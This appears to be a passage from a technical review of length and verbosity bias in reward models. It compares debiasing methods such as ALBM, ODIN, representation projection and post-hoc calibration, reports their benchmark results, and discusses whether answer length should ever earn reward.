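Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this is why existing corrections reduce accuracy. In their example, someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" typically wants a longer answer than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. They call the first question length-sensitive and the second length-neutral. In the experiments, though, they classify each pair by the lengths of its answers instead of the wording of the question. A pair counts as length-sensitive if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, and as length-neutral if it is shorter.

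They trained reward models from Vicuna 7B on WebGPT:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Length–reward correlation | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive method (ALBM) | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Length balancing and ODIN, which separates length into its own output head, both more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. Some increase is unavoidable. A model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on those pairs and get every length-neutral pair wrong, so any reduction in the length bonus removes errors on length-neutral pairs but adds them on length-sensitive ones. But both methods ended up with more errors when the chosen answer was longer, so they seem to have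 learned a mild preference for short answers.

The division by pair also makes it hard to tell how much of the damage is real. Length-sensitive pairs include some where annotators skimmed both answers and picked one just because it was longer. A debiased model that disagrees with such a label is marked wrong, even though it may have picked the better answer.

### Putting length back

The method that Bu and colleagues propose, ALBM, trains ODIN's two heads but keeps the length head instead of discarding it. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

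$$r(x, y) = r^{Q}(x, y) + g(x)\, r^{L}(x, y)$$

The combined reward is r^Q + g(x) r^L, where r^Q and r^L are the quality and length rewards and g(x) is the weight on length for prompt x. Suppose a short answer has a quality reward of 1.0 and a length reward of 0.2, and a long one has 0.8 and 1.2. If g is 0.1, the short answer scores higher, 1.02 to 0.92. If g is 0.8, the long answer scores higher, 1.76 to 1.16. The Bradley-Terry loss on the combined reward trains all three heads, so nobody has to label the prompts where longer answers are better. The extra heads add less than 1% to the time needed to score an answer.

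In the table, ALBM has the highest accuracy and reduces the errors on length-neutral pairs without doubling those on length-sensitive ones. But it leads ordinary training by only one point, and the table isn't precise enough to support that lead. The share of length-sensitive pairs implied by the overall accuracy and the two error rates should be the same in every row, but it ranges from about 50% to 61%. In the four other combinations of model and dataset that Bu and colleagues tried, ALBM was always more accurate than length balancing and ODIN, but it was less accurate than ordinary training in three.

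The policies give better evidence. Bu and colleagues trained one with each reward and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward, which averaged 261 tokens. Here are the win rates, counting ties as half:

| Policy | Average length in tokens | All questions | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 33% | 30% | 36% |
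| Length balancing | 125 | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| ODIN | 206 | 48.5% | 43% | 54% |
| ALBM | 228 | 54.5% | 55% | 54% |

ODIN and ALBM did equally well on length-neutral questions and differed only on length-sensitive ones, as the argument predicts. GPT-4o may favour long answers, which would count against ODIN but can't explain why ALBM's shorter answers beat the ordinary policy's. *Reward Bias Substitution* objects that the comparison matched policies by training step rather than answer length, so a differently tuned ODIN might have done better.

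ALBM's prompt head learns how much length influenced the annotators on each kind of prompt, not how much it should have, and ALBM's scores can't reveal this weakness. If people skim most when the question calls for a long answer, the head learns the effect of their skimming as if it were a legitimate preference. Bu and colleagues show that ALBM's reliance on length varies across four Reddit forums roughly as human ratings do, but length could have biased those ratings in the same way.

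### When the correction goes too far

A reward model has been overcorrected if removing one bias makes it worse at picking good answers or gives it the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found signs of this in released models. Developers had trained the newer reward models on curated data meant to reduce bias toward wordy answers. The table shows how often each model picked the correct answer in the school mathematics test, before and after Fein and colleagues' proposed correction.

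| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |

Before the correction, the AllenAI model preferred the wrong answer 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when the correct one was padded. Padding is no reason to prefer a wrong answer, even if a reader might well like the concise version of a correct solution better. Fein and colleagues blame the curation, which is plausible, but they had no uncurated versions of the same models to compare. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the padded versions may also have introduced some confusing explanations,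 in which case part of the penalty was justified.

Their correction removes a direction from the reward model's hidden representation. For each question, they feed the model the padded and the concise correct answers and record the final hidden state, h, for each. They subtract the average state for concise answers from the average for padded ones and scale the result to unit length. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity with correctness held fixed. For every new answer, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

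$$h' = h - (p^{\top} h)\, p$$

The model then computes the reward from h′. The subtraction lowers the rewards of verbose answers if the model favored verbosity and raises them if the model penalized it. The developer therefore doesn't need to know which way the bias runs, but someone must name verbosity and produce the contrasting answers. When the last layer is linear, this method has the same effect as BiasReducer's edit at full strength, though the two find the direction differently. Unlike the fixed subtraction that Sun and colleagues tested, this method removes only as much of the direction as each answer's representation contains.

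The projection nearly closed the gap between padded and concise answers for most of the models, and the newer models' accuracy on concise answers hardly changed. But the older DeBERTa model's accuracy on padded answers dropped to about chance, so length had accounted for nearly all of its apparent skill.

Results outside mathematics are more mixed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after correction, and the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to general prompts, after fitting the verbosity direction to prompts of that kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the picks of four corrected models beat those of the uncorrected versions, with length-adjusted win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The corrected AllenAI model, which had gained most on padded mathematics, won only 46.2%. A length penalty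 that was a mistake on padded solutions may have been useful on open-ended questions, where long answers can go off topic.

*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the study by Fein and colleagues, also retested Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, which subtracts a fitted length curve from finished scores. On general prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between length and reward across pooled answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and three relied on length more strongly than before. On school mathematics, every model favored longer solutions after calibration, and the AllenAI model's accuracy in picking answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

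A likely reason is that prompts differ in both the length and the typical reward of their answers. Hard math problems, for instance, could have long solutions with low scores. The fitted curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would give long solutions a bonus. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would think the correction had worked.

*Reward Bias Substitution* traces overcorrection to two causes. The developer may have corrected a real bias too strongly, in which case a weaker correction would help. Or the feature may have carried real information about quality, in which case a weaker correction generally won't fix the problem. A developer can investigate by training policies with the correction at several strengths and measuring the quality of their answers. If some intermediate strength beats no correction, there is a real bias to remove. If every strength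 makes the answers worse, the correction is probably removing something useful.

### Should length ever count?

One position is that length should never count in itself. A fuller answer is better because of its content, so a reward model should reward that content directly, and any extra reward for length encourages padding. Fein and colleagues take a limited form of this view. They ask only that verbosity make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so rewards may still correlate with length overall.

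The other position is that length should count as much as users want it to. Zhao and colleagues note that users sometimes ask for longer answers. Someone who requests a 1,000-word essay has made length part of the task, while someone reading on a phone may want two sentences even if a third would add something true. Formatting can also be part of the task, as when someone asks for a table. SteerRM's edit switches off formatting features for every prompt, which could make it harder for a reward model to detect a missing table.

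The two positions mostly agree about extreme cases. Neither supports padding, and a person who holds the first can treat a requested length as part of the content to check. They differ when the reward model can't judge content well enough. In the 70/65 example, a strict rule against using length lowers accuracy by five points because the model's only other cue is weak. Someone using the reward model to sort existing human-written answers might reasonably keep the length bonus. The case for removing it is much stronger when training a policy, because the policy can make its answers longer at will and the bonus will soon stop tracking quality.

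### Measurements that bear on the choice

A drop in accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy split, like the one with patterning, shows how much style had been helping the model pick correct answers. If Normal accuracy drops too, the method has probably removed information about content as well as a style bonus. But RM-Bench can't show whether the bonus was justified, because it uses the same three styles regardless of which one the user would want.

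Accuracy on length-sensitive pairs comes closer to answering that question, since people did choose the longer answers in those pairs. But a model loses accuracy both when it drops a justified preference and when it corrects a careless label. Developers should report this accuracy beside accuracy on length-neutral pairs, as Bu and colleagues do, and preferably for each kind of prompt.

Human ratings at matched length show whether an answer has merits besides its length. Hu and colleagues automate this with AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. By this measure, DPO still improved models, but by less than the ordinary benchmark had suggested. However, matching lengths doesn't penalise a model for choosing the wrong length. If a model writes 400 words in reply to a request for a date, AdapAlpaca compares them with another answer of about 400 words.

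The most direct evidence would come from careful readers rereading a random sample of training pairs. Suppose hurried annotators chose the longer answer 70% of the time and careful readers choose it 60% of the time. The deserved bonus is then log(60/40), or 0.41, instead of log(70/30), or 0.85. To reach it, a developer would multiply the loss on the counterexample pairs by 1.56, whereas full balancing would use 2.33. With 500 reread pairs, the 60% estimate would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the right multiplier would probably lie between 1.3 and 1.9. This range excludes both ordinary training, which uses a multiplier of 1, and full balancing.

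Rereading can't show whether longer answers are better because they are fuller or because careful writers tend to write more, so a developer would also need to run the rewriting test before training a policy on the reward. If longer versions by the same writer turn out to be no better, even the bonus of 0.41 would reward padding.
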